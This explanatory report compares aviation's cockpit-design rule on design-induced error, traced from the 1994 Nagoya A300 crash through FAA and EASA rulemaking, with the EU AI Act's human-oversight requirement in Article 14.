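# Aviation's Rules on Design-Induced Error Compared with Human Oversight Requirements for AI

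## What are the two kinds of rule, and why compare them?

Section 25.1302, an aviation rule on cockpit design, has applied to new types of large aeroplane in Europe since 2007 and in the United States since 2013. It requires manufacturers to show that trained pilots can use the cockpit equipment safely, and that the equipment helps them notice and recover from the mistakes they are likely to make with it. Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) similarly requires the makers of certain AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This requirement starts to apply in December 2027. Aviation regulators wrote their rule after long study of accidents, prompted by one accident in particular.

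### The Nagoya accident

On the evening of 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei with 271 people aboard, was approaching Nagoya, Japan. The first officer was flying by hand. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructs the next 100 seconds from the flight recorders.

At about 1,070 feet the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which is close to the thrust levers. It puts the aircraft into go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. The engines gained power and the aircraft levelled off. The captain noticed, told him to disengage it, and warned him twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots. Neither man clearly mentions this on the voice recording.

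An airliner's tail has two surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. The pilot's control column moves the elevator, which runs along the rear edge of the larger horizontal stabiliser. The stabiliser sets the aircraft's balance (its "trim"), and the autopilot can move it. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots were commanding a climb. The captain had told the first officer to get back down to the normal approach path, and the first officer pushed the column forward. Over 18 seconds the autopilots moved the stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit, while the elevator moved the other way. The two roughly cancelled out, so the aircraft kept descending towards the runway.

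The autopilots stayed on for only about 30 seconds, but the stabiliser remained where they had left it. At about 510 feet the captain took the controls. Around the same time, an automatic protection against stalling added thrust, which on this aircraft also pushes the nose up. The captain abandoned the landing and added more thrust. Full nose-down elevator could not stop the nose from rising. The aircraft pitched up to 52 degrees, slowed to 78 knots, stalled and fell beside the runway. Seven passengers survived and 264 people died.

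In a letter of August 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported no failure of the engines, flight controls or structure, and ruled out the weather as a cause. The problem was the autopilot's logic. Above 1,500 feet, a push of about 33 pounds on the column disconnected the autopilot. Below that height, in landing or go-around mode, the same push left it connected, and it trimmed the stabiliser against the pilot. Trimming by hand produced an audible signal, but the autopilot moved the stabiliser almost silently, and the cockpit had no warning light for an aircraft out of trim. Pilots of Boeing and Douglas aircraft could disconnect the autopilot in several ways at any height. The NTSB thought that either a disconnection or an alert would probably have prevented the crash.

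A similar incident had happened in February 1991, when the crew of an Interflug A310, a related Airbus, unknowingly worked against the autopilot on approach to Moscow. The aircraft pitched up severely three times before they regained control. Airbus published a software change for the A300-600 in June 1993 but did not class it as mandatory, and China Airlines had not installed it on the Nagoya aircraft.

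### Mode confusion and design-induced error

Airbus could point to its operating manual, which told pilots not to override the autopilot. On that reading, the crew broke a written instruction. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve factors in its report. Several are criticisms of the crew, including the captain's poor judgment of the situation, his late takeover, and the two men's bad coordination. But the list also includes the go lever, which a pilot could trigger by accident while using the thrust levers normally, the lack of any direct warning that the aircraft was out of trim, and a manual that described the automatic system unclearly.

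A design-induced error is a user's mistake that the design of controls, displays or system behaviour helped to cause. "Induced" is slightly misleading, since the design need not force the mistake and the user may still be partly to blame. The term implies only that a different design would have made the mistake less likely, or easier to notice and undo.

Mode confusion is a common form of design-induced error. A mode is a setting that changes what an automatic system does, and often what a given control does. Users are in mode confusion when they act as though the system were in a different mode, or when they misjudge what the active mode will do. The Nagoya crash was mostly the second kind. The captain knew that the aircraft was in go-around mode and said so repeatedly, but according to the NTSB, neither pilot understood that the autopilot was trimming the nose up against them.

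The accident led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set up a team of specialists to study how crews and cockpit automation work together. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), the team's report, covered aircraft from Airbus, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker, and the team heard concern about mode awareness on all of them. Pilots can lose track of the active mode partly because it is shown by short codes on a display, and they can easily miss a change unless they are looking there when it happens. Some modes also change without any action by the crew. On certain Boeing aircraft, if the speed drifted too far during a programmed descent, the code changed from "VNAV PTH" to "VNAV SPD", which was the crew's only notice that the aircraft would no longer follow the planned descent.

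The Japanese commission recommended more pilot training but doubted that it would be enough, because crews rarely use some of these functions, people think less well under stress, and an emergency leaves little time. It therefore also asked the French authorities to review the design with Airbus. The FAA took the same view when it adopted its own rule, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). It said that even trained, qualified and alert crew members make errors, and that cockpit design can affect how often they make them and what the consequences are.

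### How an aircraft design wins approval

The A300-600R had official approval when it crashed. Before a new type of aircraft may enter service, a regulator must issue a type certificate for the design. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains the process in *From idea to the sky*. The company seeking the certificate, called the applicant, presents its design, and the regulator then sets the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. The list starts with the rules in force on the day of application. If the existing rules do not cover a feature of the design, EASA writes special conditions for it, as it did for a new fuel tank in the Airbus A321XLR.

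The applicant and the regulator next agree on the means of compliance, the kind of evidence that will count for each rule. EASA's shorter guide, *Aircraft certification*, mentions analysis, simulation, ground tests and flight tests. The applicant then shows that the aircraft complies, while the regulator's experts read the documents and watch some of the tests, checking more closely where the risk is greater. The whole process usually takes five to seven years for a large airliner. Even the A321XLR, a modified version of an existing aircraft, took more than 400 technical meetings and 900 hours of test flying.

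After issuing a certificate, the regulator can still order every operator to fix a dangerous flaw that appears in service. After the Nagoya crash, the French authority gave airlines 24 months to install an autopilot change that Airbus had previously only recommended, and the FAA gave American operators 60 days.

A certificate shows that a design met the applicable rules, but it shows very little about hazards that no rule covers. In 1996 an FAA team found that the design rules for large aircraft treated human performance mainly as a matter of workload, and it recommended that regulators also assess whether a design might induce errors. Section 25.1302 eventually filled that gap.

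### How the AI Act works

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest product requirements, including Article 14, apply only to AI systems classed as high-risk. *High-risk AI systems*, published for companies by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can fall into that class. It can be a safety component of a product, such as a medical device or a toy, that already needs an outside check under EU law. Or it can serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services.

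In its guide to *Essential Services*, the European Commission gives the example of a system that decides whether a person is entitled to public benefits. Suppose a software company builds such a system and a city welfare office uses it. Under Article 3 of the Act, the company is the provider because it develops the system and places it on the market under its own name. The welfare office is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The Act has no short name for the caseworker who reviews the system's recommendations, and refers only to the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". This report calls that person the overseer.

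Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. This is the nearest equivalent to type certification, but only a loose one, because an aircraft maker always has to convince a regulator, while our imaginary software company would assess itself. For the purposes listed in Annex III, outside assessors currently have a role only in biometrics, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer.

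The provider could make that task easier by following a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that spells out how to meet a legal requirement. Standards are voluntary, but if a provider follows one, its system is legally presumed to comply.

### Two ways for the person in charge to fail

Article 14, in the Commission's current text, names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Pilots knew of the problem long before this law. In a safety report that the FAA's team quoted in 1996, one pilot described a colleague who had been following the flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to steer. If he had kept following it, the aircraft would have stalled at full power. The pilot who wrote the report also worried about a growing "detrimental reliance" on cockpit automation.

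This is a different failure from the one at Nagoya. There the autopilot worked as programmed in go-around mode. The pilots made the mistakes, but the design made the initial slip easy and its effects hard to see. If the benefits system wrongly rates a claimant as ineligible and the caseworker signs the refusal, the error begins in the system and the caseworker fails in the job of catching it.

The two can overlap. If the screen shows a confident score without reasons, and refusing the claim takes one click while disagreeing with the system takes a written justification, the design has helped cause the caseworker's failure. The distinction still matters because the two call for different evidence. Observers can find the errors a cockpit provokes by putting crews through realistic flights and recording what goes wrong. Testing whether overseers catch a machine's errors requires first knowing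 which of its outputs are wrong. For a benefits claim, that may take weeks to establish, and two experts may disagree.

### Which came first, the duty or the method?

The central requirements of the two laws are similar. Section 25.1302 requires cockpit equipment to behave in a way that lets the crew "intervene in a manner appropriate to the task". Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse an AI system's output, and to stop the system safely. Both laws make the designer responsible for making this possible, and a warning in the manual is not enough to comply with either.

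The two rules developed in opposite orders. In aviation, the binding rule came after the accidents and the research, and the FAA published draft guidance on how to comply alongside the draft rule it put out for comment in February 2011. The EU set the duty before the technical detail was ready. It had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to work out that detail for the high-risk requirements, and the Commission acknowledges in *Scope and objectives* that they missed their August 2025 deadline. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk requirements, giving the late standards as one of its reasons. The date for systems with an Annex III purpose moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

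Aviation gathered evidence before it wrote its rule, and passengers died in crashes while that evidence built up, so the EU was not necessarily wrong to write its rule first. Aviation also had detailed accident evidence, which AI oversight mostly lacks. Investigators can use a crashed airliner's wreckage and flight recorders to work out, to the second, who operated which control. A wrongly refused benefits claim may leave only a letter, and nobody may ever count it as an accident. An AI equivalent of the Nagoya report could therefore take a very long time to appear. But a provider preparing to comply with Article 14 today has no agreed way to show that it has met its legal duty. Aviation has worked on a version of that problem for about three decades.

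## Why did aviation take from 1996 to 2013 to adopt its rule?

Almost seventeen years passed between the FAA team's report of 18 June 1996 and the American version of section 25.1302, which the FAA published on 3 May 2013. Regulators spent roughly half of that time learning things the rule depended on, and the published records show little new work on the rule during the rest.

| Period | Rough length | Step | Where the time went |
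|---|---|---|---|
| March 1995 to June 1996 | 15 months | FAA team studies crews and automation | Collecting evidence |
| June 1996 to July 1999 | 3 years | No joint group yet | Mostly waiting |
| July 1999 to June 2004 | 5 years | US-European working group | Finding gaps in existing rules, drafting, harmonising |
| June 2004 to 2007 | 3 years | EASA consults and adopts its rule | Improving the guidance, some waiting |
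| 2007 to February 2011 | 3½ years | FAA prepares its proposal | Mostly waiting |
| February 2011 to May 2013 | 2¼ years | FAA takes comments and adopts its rule | Answering comments, mostly waiting |

"Waiting" is a judgment from published documents. Officials may have done work in those years that left no trace there.

### The 1996 report

The FAA chartered its team on 1 March 1995, ten months after the Nagoya crash, and gave it twelve months from its first meeting to finish its work. The members included FAA engineers and test pilots, and a NASA specialist in human factors, the study of how people perform when they use equipment. Other members came from the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), through which European regulators cooperated before EASA existed. Three academic researchers advised the team.

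That schedule left no time for new experiments. The FAA's team relied on accident and incident reports, published research, and accounts that pilots had sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It also met manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations. The team could have learned little from accidents alone, because the world's jet fleet had only two or three per million departures. So it also studied what it called precursors, such as errors that crews had caught in time and difficulties in training. Such evidence can show that a problem exists, but it is poor at showing how common the problem is, because pilots choose what to report. The team could not have used it to rank cockpits by how many errors they induced.

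The team made 51 recommendations, which covered pilot training, air traffic procedures, research and language as well as cockpit design. One of them, to assess designs for induced errors, led to section 25.1302. The team wanted this assessment to be part of type certification and to cover the consequences of the errors.

The team cited the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as evidence of the need. The crew may have set the wrong rate of descent because a control panel displayed descent angle and descent speed in similar ways. Someone had raised this issue during certification, but the design was approved because the people responsible believed that other displays would make up for any confusion and that the crew would monitor the descent properly. The team concluded that this belief was apparently wrong. Certification lacked a systematic way to test the assumption that crews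 would catch the mistake.

The team admitted that it did not have such a method either. It thought that existing ways of analysing human error might be inadequate, and that developing methods acceptable to both the FAA and industry could take a long time. It wanted a working group to find out which tools already worked, which rules needed changing and what research was missing. Another group was already considering whether to add crew error to a general rule on the safety of aircraft systems, and the team asked it to leave the subject to the new working group. This made the rule more coherent, but it also gave up an approach that might have been quicker.

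The team listed shortages of money and staff among the likely barriers. It also warned that companies might avoid an improvement because linking it to safety could expose them to lawsuits, and that organisations would protect their own areas of responsibility, blame each other and complain of too much FAA scrutiny. The team had met people who believed that anyone could do human factors work because everyone is human, and people who preferred to train pilots more rather than fix a design. It worried that the FAA would not act on the report. It chose not to rank its recommendations because it feared that only the top ones would be carried out, and instead asked the FAA to create a follow-on team to set priorities.

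### Three years before the working group

The next dated step towards the rule came three years later. *Flight Crew Error* (1999), an FAA committee record, dates the task of the Human Factors Harmonization Working Group to 22 July 1999. The group belonged to the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, through which the FAA gets advice from industry and others on possible rules. "Harmonization" meant that American and European regulators would work towards the same text.

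For this rule, the three years from 1996 to 1999 look like delay, because the FAA's own team had already said in 1996 that a working group was the next step. The FAA did do other work on human factors in that time. By 1999 it had a policy memo on how its staff should review applicants' human factors plans, and it had 50 other recommendations to consider.

### What the working group learned

EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) No 15/2004* (2004) contains the fullest account of the working group's next five years. The group first checked whether the existing rules were inadequate, as the 1996 team had argued in general terms. It reviewed the regulations and their guidance in detail, starting once from theories of human performance and once from experience with aircraft in service, and found 33 deficiencies that it ranked high enough to justify changing the code.

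One rule about cockpit controls covered only their location. Others specified which way a control should move, which was little help with a cursor or with functions inside an on-screen menu. The workload rule was meant for setting the minimum crew size, so a regulator could not easily use it to object to a confusing display.

The group then had to decide what sort of rule would fill the gaps. One option was to do nothing. Another was to keep the existing rules and write better guidance for them, but EASA considered the rules too general and thought a determined applicant could use their vagueness to defend a poor design. Amending the rules one by one would have meant changing nearly every rule on a specific system, and would probably still have missed equipment not yet invented.

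For more than a year the group worked on a rule centred on crew error, which the safety studies had identified as the problem. It tried many versions but could not make the rule work. Part of the draft required applicants to prove that certain errors could not occur. The draft also seemed to invite them to calculate the probability of a human error, and the group agreed there was no sound basis for doing so. It appeared to regulate the behaviour of crews rather than the design of aircraft, and nobody found wording that would limit its scope.

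The group eventually reversed its approach and wrote requirements for design features known to prevent or reveal errors. An applicant can show that a display is readable or that a control gives feedback far more easily than it can show that pilots will not make mistakes. Because any list of features may be incomplete, the group kept a final paragraph on helping crews manage the errors that still occur.

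The group produced no usable draft that year, but the year was probably among the most useful of the seventeen. The group learned, by trying to write a rule about error, that applicants would have had great difficulty showing compliance with one. Such a rule would have been the obvious way to turn the 1996 recommendation into law, because the recommendation had asked for an evaluation of error.

The time spent on harmonising is harder to separate out, because the same people were drafting the rule and reconciling the two regulators. In one recorded dispute, the FAA objected strongly to a passage in the draft guidance that it thought excluded too much of what the rule was meant to cover. The group settled this by changing the rule instead, so that designers could assume a crew "acting in good faith". It meant to delete the disputed passage but left it in the draft through an editing mistake,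 and the FAA had to ask for its removal again in 2005.

New aircraft received some scrutiny in the meantime. On 15 March 2001 the JAA issued an interim policy on human factors in cockpit design, which regulators applied to novel features through special conditions. EASA listed the Airbus A380, the Boeing 7E7 (later renamed the 787) and the Embraer 170 and 190 among the programmes affected. Airbus later said the policy had already required "heavy additional demonstrations" from manufacturers. For novel equipment seeking European approval, the practical gap after the 1996 report was therefore closer to five years than to seventeen. The policy covered only new features, so regulators could still miss a known weakness in a familiar design.

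### Europe goes first

The working group reported on 15 June 2004, and EASA published its proposal five months later, on 22 November. EASA had reason to hurry because it had recently taken over rulemaking for large aircraft, and the JAA's interim policy had no legal standing with it. EASA reasoned that without a rule of its own, European requirements would return to what they had been before 2001.

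The process then slowed down. EASA had 82 comments by the deadline of 22 February 2005, but its *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 15-2004* gave readers until 20 May 2007 to react to the agency's answers.

EASA spent some of those two years making substantive improvements to the draft guidance. The FAA pointed out that the guidance explained how to judge whether a crew could manage an error, but not how to identify which errors an applicant had to consider. This was a serious gap, and EASA accepted the criticism in principle and revised the text. Honeywell found the guidance so confusing that it wanted a whole section rewritten, and EASA agreed.

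EASA conceded less on the rule itself. Raytheon wanted it to delete the requirement that equipment behave predictably, arguing that what cockpit equipment does often depends on air traffic and conditions outside the aircraft. EASA kept the requirement because it was the part that dealt with automation, and clarified the guidance instead. Honeywell also feared that closer scrutiny of novel equipment would penalise innovators. Bombardier made the same objection more sharply, arguing that manufacturers would gain by keeping old systems with poor human factors, because improving them would bring rigorous new requirements. EASA noted the point but did not change the rule in response.

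Airbus asked EASA not to act before the FAA, because two different rules would add costs. EASA replied that the FAA intended to follow its lead and would probably begin formal rulemaking immediately after EASA published its text. The FAA had already drafted its own guidance.

The FAA dates the European rule to 2006 in both its own proposal and its final rule, but EASA's text cites a 2007 decision. The 2007 date must be right, because EASA had promised to wait at least two months after publishing its answers to comments before issuing the rule, and it was accepting reactions to those answers in May 2007.

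### America follows

The FAA published its proposal on 3 February 2011, more than three years after Europe had acted. The delay is hard to attribute to a need for more research, because the proposal rested on the working group's 2004 report and its stated aim was to remove the difference between American and European rules. The FAA wrote that regulators had sometimes accepted designs known to contribute to error because they expected training or procedures to compensate, and that this might be inappropriate. EASA had made the same argument in nearly the same words in 2004. The American text still had to pass legal and management review, but the FAA did not explain why it took so long.

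Six organisations commented: Airbus, Boeing, Cessna, Garmin, Mitsubishi and the Air Line Pilots Association. The FAA recorded in 2013 that none of them opposed the rule. Boeing welcomed it and the pilots' union supported it.

Cessna called the rule's content "good and valuable" but objected to almost everything about putting it into practice. It expected to pay for human factors specialists and a more methodical approach to certification, and, like Garmin, it asked who would have authority to approve compliance. It also warned that regulators had little experience with such "highly subjective criteria", so different agencies, and even different offices within one agency, would reach different conclusions. The FAA answered that disagreement comes from having no criteria, and that the rule and its guidance would reduce it. That is partly right, but two competent assessors can still differ over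 whether a display is "unambiguous", and the FAA itself expected to refine the methods of compliance as it gained experience.

Garmin raised a more awkward objection, that "very few applicants have truly complied with the EASA rule". Few manufacturers had certified an all-new aircraft since 2006. Most projects modified an existing aircraft, and those applicants often did not have to meet the latest rules. Garmin had an interest in the outcome and gave no figures, but the FAA did not dispute the claim. It responded only on cost, saying it had already counted the expense of applying newer rules to significant modifications when it adopted an earlier rule on changed aircraft.

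### A rule with no added cost or benefit

Both companies disputed the FAA's conclusion that its rule would add no costs for manufacturers and no safety benefit.

The European rule was already in force, and the FAA found that current manufacturers already met it or intended to. They would therefore spend the same money and build the same cockpits whether or not the United States adopted a matching rule. By this reasoning, all the costs and prevented accidents were due to the European rule. The American rule would add only the benefits of cooperation between regulators, which according to the 2011 proposal included less paperwork and data collection for companies seeking approval in both the United States and Europe.

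The logic holds if manufacturers did comply with the European rule, but "intend to meet" is a weaker claim than "meet". It also leaves open whether the requirement was worth its cost. In 2004, EASA expected initial certification costs to rise and judged that safety gains would balance them, but it decided that a full impact assessment was not feasible in the time available. The FAA then found that its rule did not warrant a full evaluation. Both regulators adopted the requirement without publishing a complete estimate of its costs and benefits.

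The FAA also stated that it had received no comments on its finding that the rule would add no cost, but the same document includes its replies to Cessna and Garmin on that subject.

The comment period closed on 4 April 2011, and the final rule came 25 months later. The FAA did not change the wording in response to the comments. The only change it described was its own clarification, which stated the duty to provide controls separately from the duty to provide information. Those two years gave applicants legal certainty but added almost nothing to what was known about cockpit error.

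### What remained unsolved in 2013

The American rule took effect on 2 July 2013. On 8 September, the FAA received another large study of cockpit automation, by the Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013). The group, set up jointly by an FAA advisory committee and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, analysed safety and operational data on the systems crews use to control an aircraft's flight path and presented 29 findings and 18 recommendations.

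*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a reference article about the group's report, describes the report as the first comprehensive review of the subject since 1996. The report's themes included the complexity of aircraft systems and flight operations, and concern that pilots were losing knowledge and skills. The 1996 team had raised both problems. It had described automation that surprised crews, and pilots whose manual flying had deteriorated because they rarely flew by hand.

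This persistence is weak evidence of whether section 25.1302 works. The American rule was two months old, and if Garmin was right, few aircraft had yet been assessed in full under the European one. Better cockpit design could also solve only part of the problem. The FAA had stated that it did not expect designers to compensate for deficiencies in pilots' training or experience, so airlines and the separate rules on training still had to address the loss of flying skills.

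## What must an aircraft maker show about its cockpit?

Section 25.1302 consists of an opening paragraph and four lettered requirements. The FAA adopted the American text in 2013 and had not amended it as of August 2026. The rule covers installed equipment that pilots use to operate the aircraft from their normal seats. The applicant must show that this equipment, both on its own and in combination with the rest of the cockpit, allows qualified crew members trained on it to safely perform all the tasks that go with its purpose.

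Most of the explanation is in an advisory circular, a guidance document that the FAA issued the same day as the rule. The circular is not binding. Applicants may propose other ways of complying, and the FAA can demand more evidence or a design change if it finds that following the circular would not satisfy the rule.

The applicant starts by stating what each piece of equipment is for and what the crew will do with it. The FAA does not accept a statement that a new display will "enhance situation awareness", because many displays do that in different ways. It wants to know which assessments, decisions and actions the crew will base on the display, and what other information they will combine with it. This detail matters because the rest of the rule defines its requirements in terms of "the task", so leaving a difficult task out of the description would make the equipment easier to approve.

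The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the rule to mention abnormal conditions as well as normal flight, but the FAA replied that the rule already applied to both. The rule does not apply to the portable devices many pilots use for charts and manuals, even if a device shows something that conflicts with an installed display.

### Controls, information and feedback

Paragraph (a) requires the cockpit to have the controls and information that the crew needs for its tasks. EASA wrote in its 2007 guidance that this may seem obvious, but that its review of the older rules had shown the need for an explicit requirement. Cessna read the paragraph as requiring the flight manual to describe every function of every device. The FAA answered that a major purpose of the rule was for the installed equipment, rather than the manual, to give pilots the information they need. So a manual instruction alone,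 like the one the Nagoya crew broke, would not satisfy paragraph (a).

Paragraph (b) sets standards for those controls and that information:

- **Clarity and precision.** Pilots must be able to read the information and understand it in the context of what they are doing, and they must be able to tell one control from another. Too little precision prevents them from doing the task, but too much can make a display hard to read.
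- **Access.** Controls and information must suit the "urgency, frequency, and duration" of the task. The FAA expects a control that pilots need often or in a hurry to take few steps. A rarely used one can be harder to reach.
- **Awareness of effects.** Pilots must be able to see what their own actions have done to the aircraft, if safety depends on their knowing. The position of a switch is not enough if they need to know how the system actually responded to it.

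The condition in the last item is open to dispute, because the applicant and the regulator must first agree which effects a crew needs to know about.

### Behaviour that pilots can predict

Paragraph (c) is the rule's main provision against mode confusion. It requires the equipment's behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous" wherever it matters to the crew's work. The FAA explains that a qualified crew must be able to tell what the system is doing and why, without needing to know its computer code. Pilots must also be able to remember enough about the system to predict what it will do next in foreseeable circumstances, whether they act or the situation changes.

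Compliance therefore depends on the system's behaviour as pilots perceive it, which is shaped by the controls and displays as well as the underlying logic. A system with complicated logic can comply if pilots can easily follow what it does. If the display hides an important change, a system can fail even when its logic is simple.

The FAA accepts that some autopilot selections have different results in different modes, provided the design leaves the crew in no doubt about the result. But it advises designers not to make the steps for engaging or disconnecting an autopilot mode depend on the system's current mode. The Nagoya autopilot had roughly the kind of design the FAA advises against, since whether a push on the control column disconnected it depended on the aircraft's height and the autopilot's mode.

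The FAA also recommends a simple design that always shows the current mode and gives enough notice of any mode change that the crew did not command. Pilots should be able to tell from the displays what the system is doing, what it is trying to achieve and what it will do next. The FAA does not define "enough", but pilots easily miss the short codes that announce a new mode, so an applicant cannot show that its notice is enough just by pointing to one of these codes on the screen.

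The circular makes one large exception to paragraph (c) for "automatic systems" that run with little or no human involvement, although the paragraph itself contains no such exception. The FAA's examples are engine control computers and yaw dampers, which move the rudder to stop the aircraft from swinging from side to side. The circular leaves these to other rules and distinguishes them from automated systems that pilots supervise, such as the autopilot. Few pilots would want to supervise the flow of fuel to an engine second by second, but the exception's weakness is that someone must decide, before the aircraft enters service, that the crew will hardly ever need to deal with the system.

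### A new altitude clearance

Paragraph (c) also requires the design to let the crew "intervene in a manner appropriate to the task". The FAA reads this to mean that the crew must be able to recognise the need to act, choose an action, take it, and check how the aircraft responds. It gives the example of a new altitude clearance, an air traffic controller's instruction to fly at a different height.

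Suppose that an airliner is cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet and the controller clears it to 31,000. On the FAA's account, the crew needs to know four things:

1. **Which mode is active.** The autopilot may be holding a fixed altitude or following a route and height profile stored in the flight management computer.
2. **What they can do from there.** They might command a descent at a chosen rate, for instance, or let the computer manage it.
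3. **How to select it.** On many airliners, dialling in 31,000 only sets a target, and the aircraft stays where it is until the pilot also selects a way of descending.
4. **Whether it worked.** The mode display should change, the altitude should start to fall, and the aircraft should level off at the right height.

A cockpit can fail this example even if every button works. If the pilots see 31,000 in the altitude window and assume the descent has begun, they have no reason to press anything else. They can intervene only if they notice that the aircraft hasn't started to descend.

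In 2007, EASA explained the same requirement more narrowly, as the crew's ability to take some action or change an input. But elsewhere in that guidance, it also wanted crews to understand the situation and detect failures in time.

### Four ways to manage an error

Paragraph (d) requires equipment to include, "to the extent practicable", means to help the crew manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. The FAA includes among these the errors that crews have already made with similar equipment and those that a designer would expect from general knowledge of human performance.

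Managing an error includes preventing it. The FAA accepts four ways to manage errors, and an applicant may use one or more of them. The examples below come from the circular, except the one about the pump.

| Way of managing the error | Example |
|---|---|
| The crew can detect the error, recover from it, or both | A pilot turns the wrong knob and sees an unintended heading on the display |
| The effects are evident, and the aircraft can still fly and land safely | A pilot switches off the wrong pump, the display shows it, and a second pump keeps the system working |
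| Guards, interlocks or confirmation steps discourage the error | A cover protects the switch that disconnects a generator, because the crew cannot reconnect it in flight |
| The system's logic prevents the error or its effects | The radio rejects an impossible frequency and tells the pilot |

In 2007 EASA put the four in a rough order of preference, with detection and recovery first and guards and system logic last. EASA did not explain why it ranked noticing a mistake above preventing one, but its guidance contains two likely reasons. Equipment often has no information about what the crew intends, so it cannot distinguish a wrong heading from a right one. Too many protections might also stop pilots from doing the right thing in situations the designer did not foresee, and pilots may find ways around protections that annoy them every day.

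Crews can also have trouble detecting their own errors. If a pilot accidentally shuts down a hydraulic pump, the alert may look exactly like the one for a broken pump. The FAA accepts that the crew may then discover the mistake only while working through the checklist for lost hydraulic pressure.

The Nagoya accident shows how the choice of method matters. A guard on the go lever might have prevented the first officer's slip, but pilots who abandon a landing need that lever immediately. The NTSB considered two other remedies. An out-of-trim alert would have helped the crew detect the problem, and an automatic disconnection would have ended the conflict without anyone having to diagnose it.

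The phrase "to the extent practicable" refers partly to such conflicts. The FAA does not want so many guards on an engine's shutdown control that the crew cannot use it in time. The phrase also refers to cost, because the FAA wanted to weigh the cost of requirements against their safety benefit before imposing them. Applicants can therefore argue on grounds of expense, an argument that has no basis in the wording of paragraphs (a) to (c).

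### Which errors count?

The American version of paragraph (d) excludes four kinds of error: lapses of skill in flying by hand, errors made with malicious intent, reckless acts that show a substantial disregard for safety, and errors due to violence or threats. The FAA considered that other rules already covered handling skill and that no designer could reasonably anticipate the other three kinds.

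A deliberate act can still count as an error if the pilot means well. The FAA gives the example of a crew that ignores a genuine alert because it believes the alert is false. Two manufacturers objected when this example appeared in the proposal. Mitsubishi wanted it deleted. Cessna thought it meant manufacturers would have to make pilots notice that they were deliberately ignoring something, and suggested that the FAA focus on reducing false alerts instead.

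The FAA kept the example, pointing out that another rule already required designers to limit nuisance alerts and that a crew who had received many of them may have learned to disbelieve a real one. This is a sound reason to include such errors, because the design helped cause the pilot's decision even though it was deliberate. By the same reasoning, designers have to consider the error of a pilot who pushes against an autopilot despite the manual, expecting in good faith that the nose will go down.

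### Trained crews and known flaws

Throughout the rule, the applicant may assume that the pilots are qualified and trained on the equipment. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because nobody can design an airliner cockpit that an untrained person could use safely. But the training course may not exist yet. Cessna told the FAA that manufacturers nearly always seek design approval before a training programme has been accepted, so they would have to guess how a new feature would affect training. The FAA asked only that manufacturers record novel, complex or highly integrated features, along with any new design assumptions that might affect training time or crew procedures.

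Cessna also pointed out that pilots perceive the same equipment differently depending on what they have flown before. The FAA understood the concern but did not intend the rule to address it directly. A habit that was correct in one cockpit can be a mistake in another, and because the rule assumes a trained crew, it is easier to treat such a mistake as a training problem.

Taken too far, the assumption would defeat the rule, because a manufacturer could defend almost any confusing feature by promising to teach pilots about it. In the circular, the FAA takes a firmer position than in its 2011 proposal against accepting known flaws because pilots will be trained to handle them: "We now know such an approach is often inappropriate." But it does not explain how to tell when the approach is inappropriate.

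The FAA also rejects requiring equipment to remove every risk, because this may be impracticable and may create new risks. EASA gives the example of a pilot who misunderstands a controller's spoken instruction, which does not mean that regulators should require every aircraft to have a system for receiving instructions as text. Both agencies appear to accept that training can teach pilots how to use a sound design, but should rarely be the only defence against a design feature that the designer already knows can cause errors.

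### The pilots' request for active involvement

The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the rule to go further and suggested that the FAA promote designs that keep pilots actively involved in controlling the aircraft and its systems, rather than just monitoring them. The union argued that pilots who are involved understand the situation better, are better at detecting failures and intervene sooner.

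The FAA agreed that active involvement by pilots may be desirable with some systems, but refused to require it for all systems because it might add a lot to the crew's workload. It also agreed that the design should let pilots understand the situation, detect failures and recognise in time that they need to intervene.

The two sides wanted much the same result but disagreed about whether the rule should prescribe how to achieve it. The FAA was right that the rule shouldn't require pilots to be involved in what every system does, since they gain nothing from helping an engine computer do its work. Its answer is weaker for systems such as the autopilot, where the union's concern is most plausible. The FAA could have limited the requirement to those systems, but it made no change in response to the comment. Its approach therefore works only if good displays are enough to keep a monitoring pilot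 alert and informed, which a regulator cannot establish by writing a rule.

### How the American and European texts differ

The European and American rules were close in 2013. Europe's 2007 version let designers assume a crew "acting in good faith", while the American one lists malice, recklessness and violence as separate exceptions. The FAA said it intended the same effect. The American rule also requires equipment to "incorporate means" of managing errors, while the European one requires only that it enable the crew to manage them.

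Europe has since changed both its rule and its guidance. EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2022) proposed the changes as part of a wider revision, based on experience with aircraft in service and recent certification projects. Only eight of the 145 comments EASA received were about the wording of this rule. EASA published the resulting Amendment 28 in December 2023.

Most of the new wording in EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Large Aeroplanes (CS-25)* (2023) is tidier but no stricter. However, the amendment also appears to delete "to the extent practicable" from paragraph (d), which could matter more because it would remove the textual basis for arguing that a means of managing errors costs too much. The practical effect may be small, because EASA still accepts that designers cannot prevent every error.

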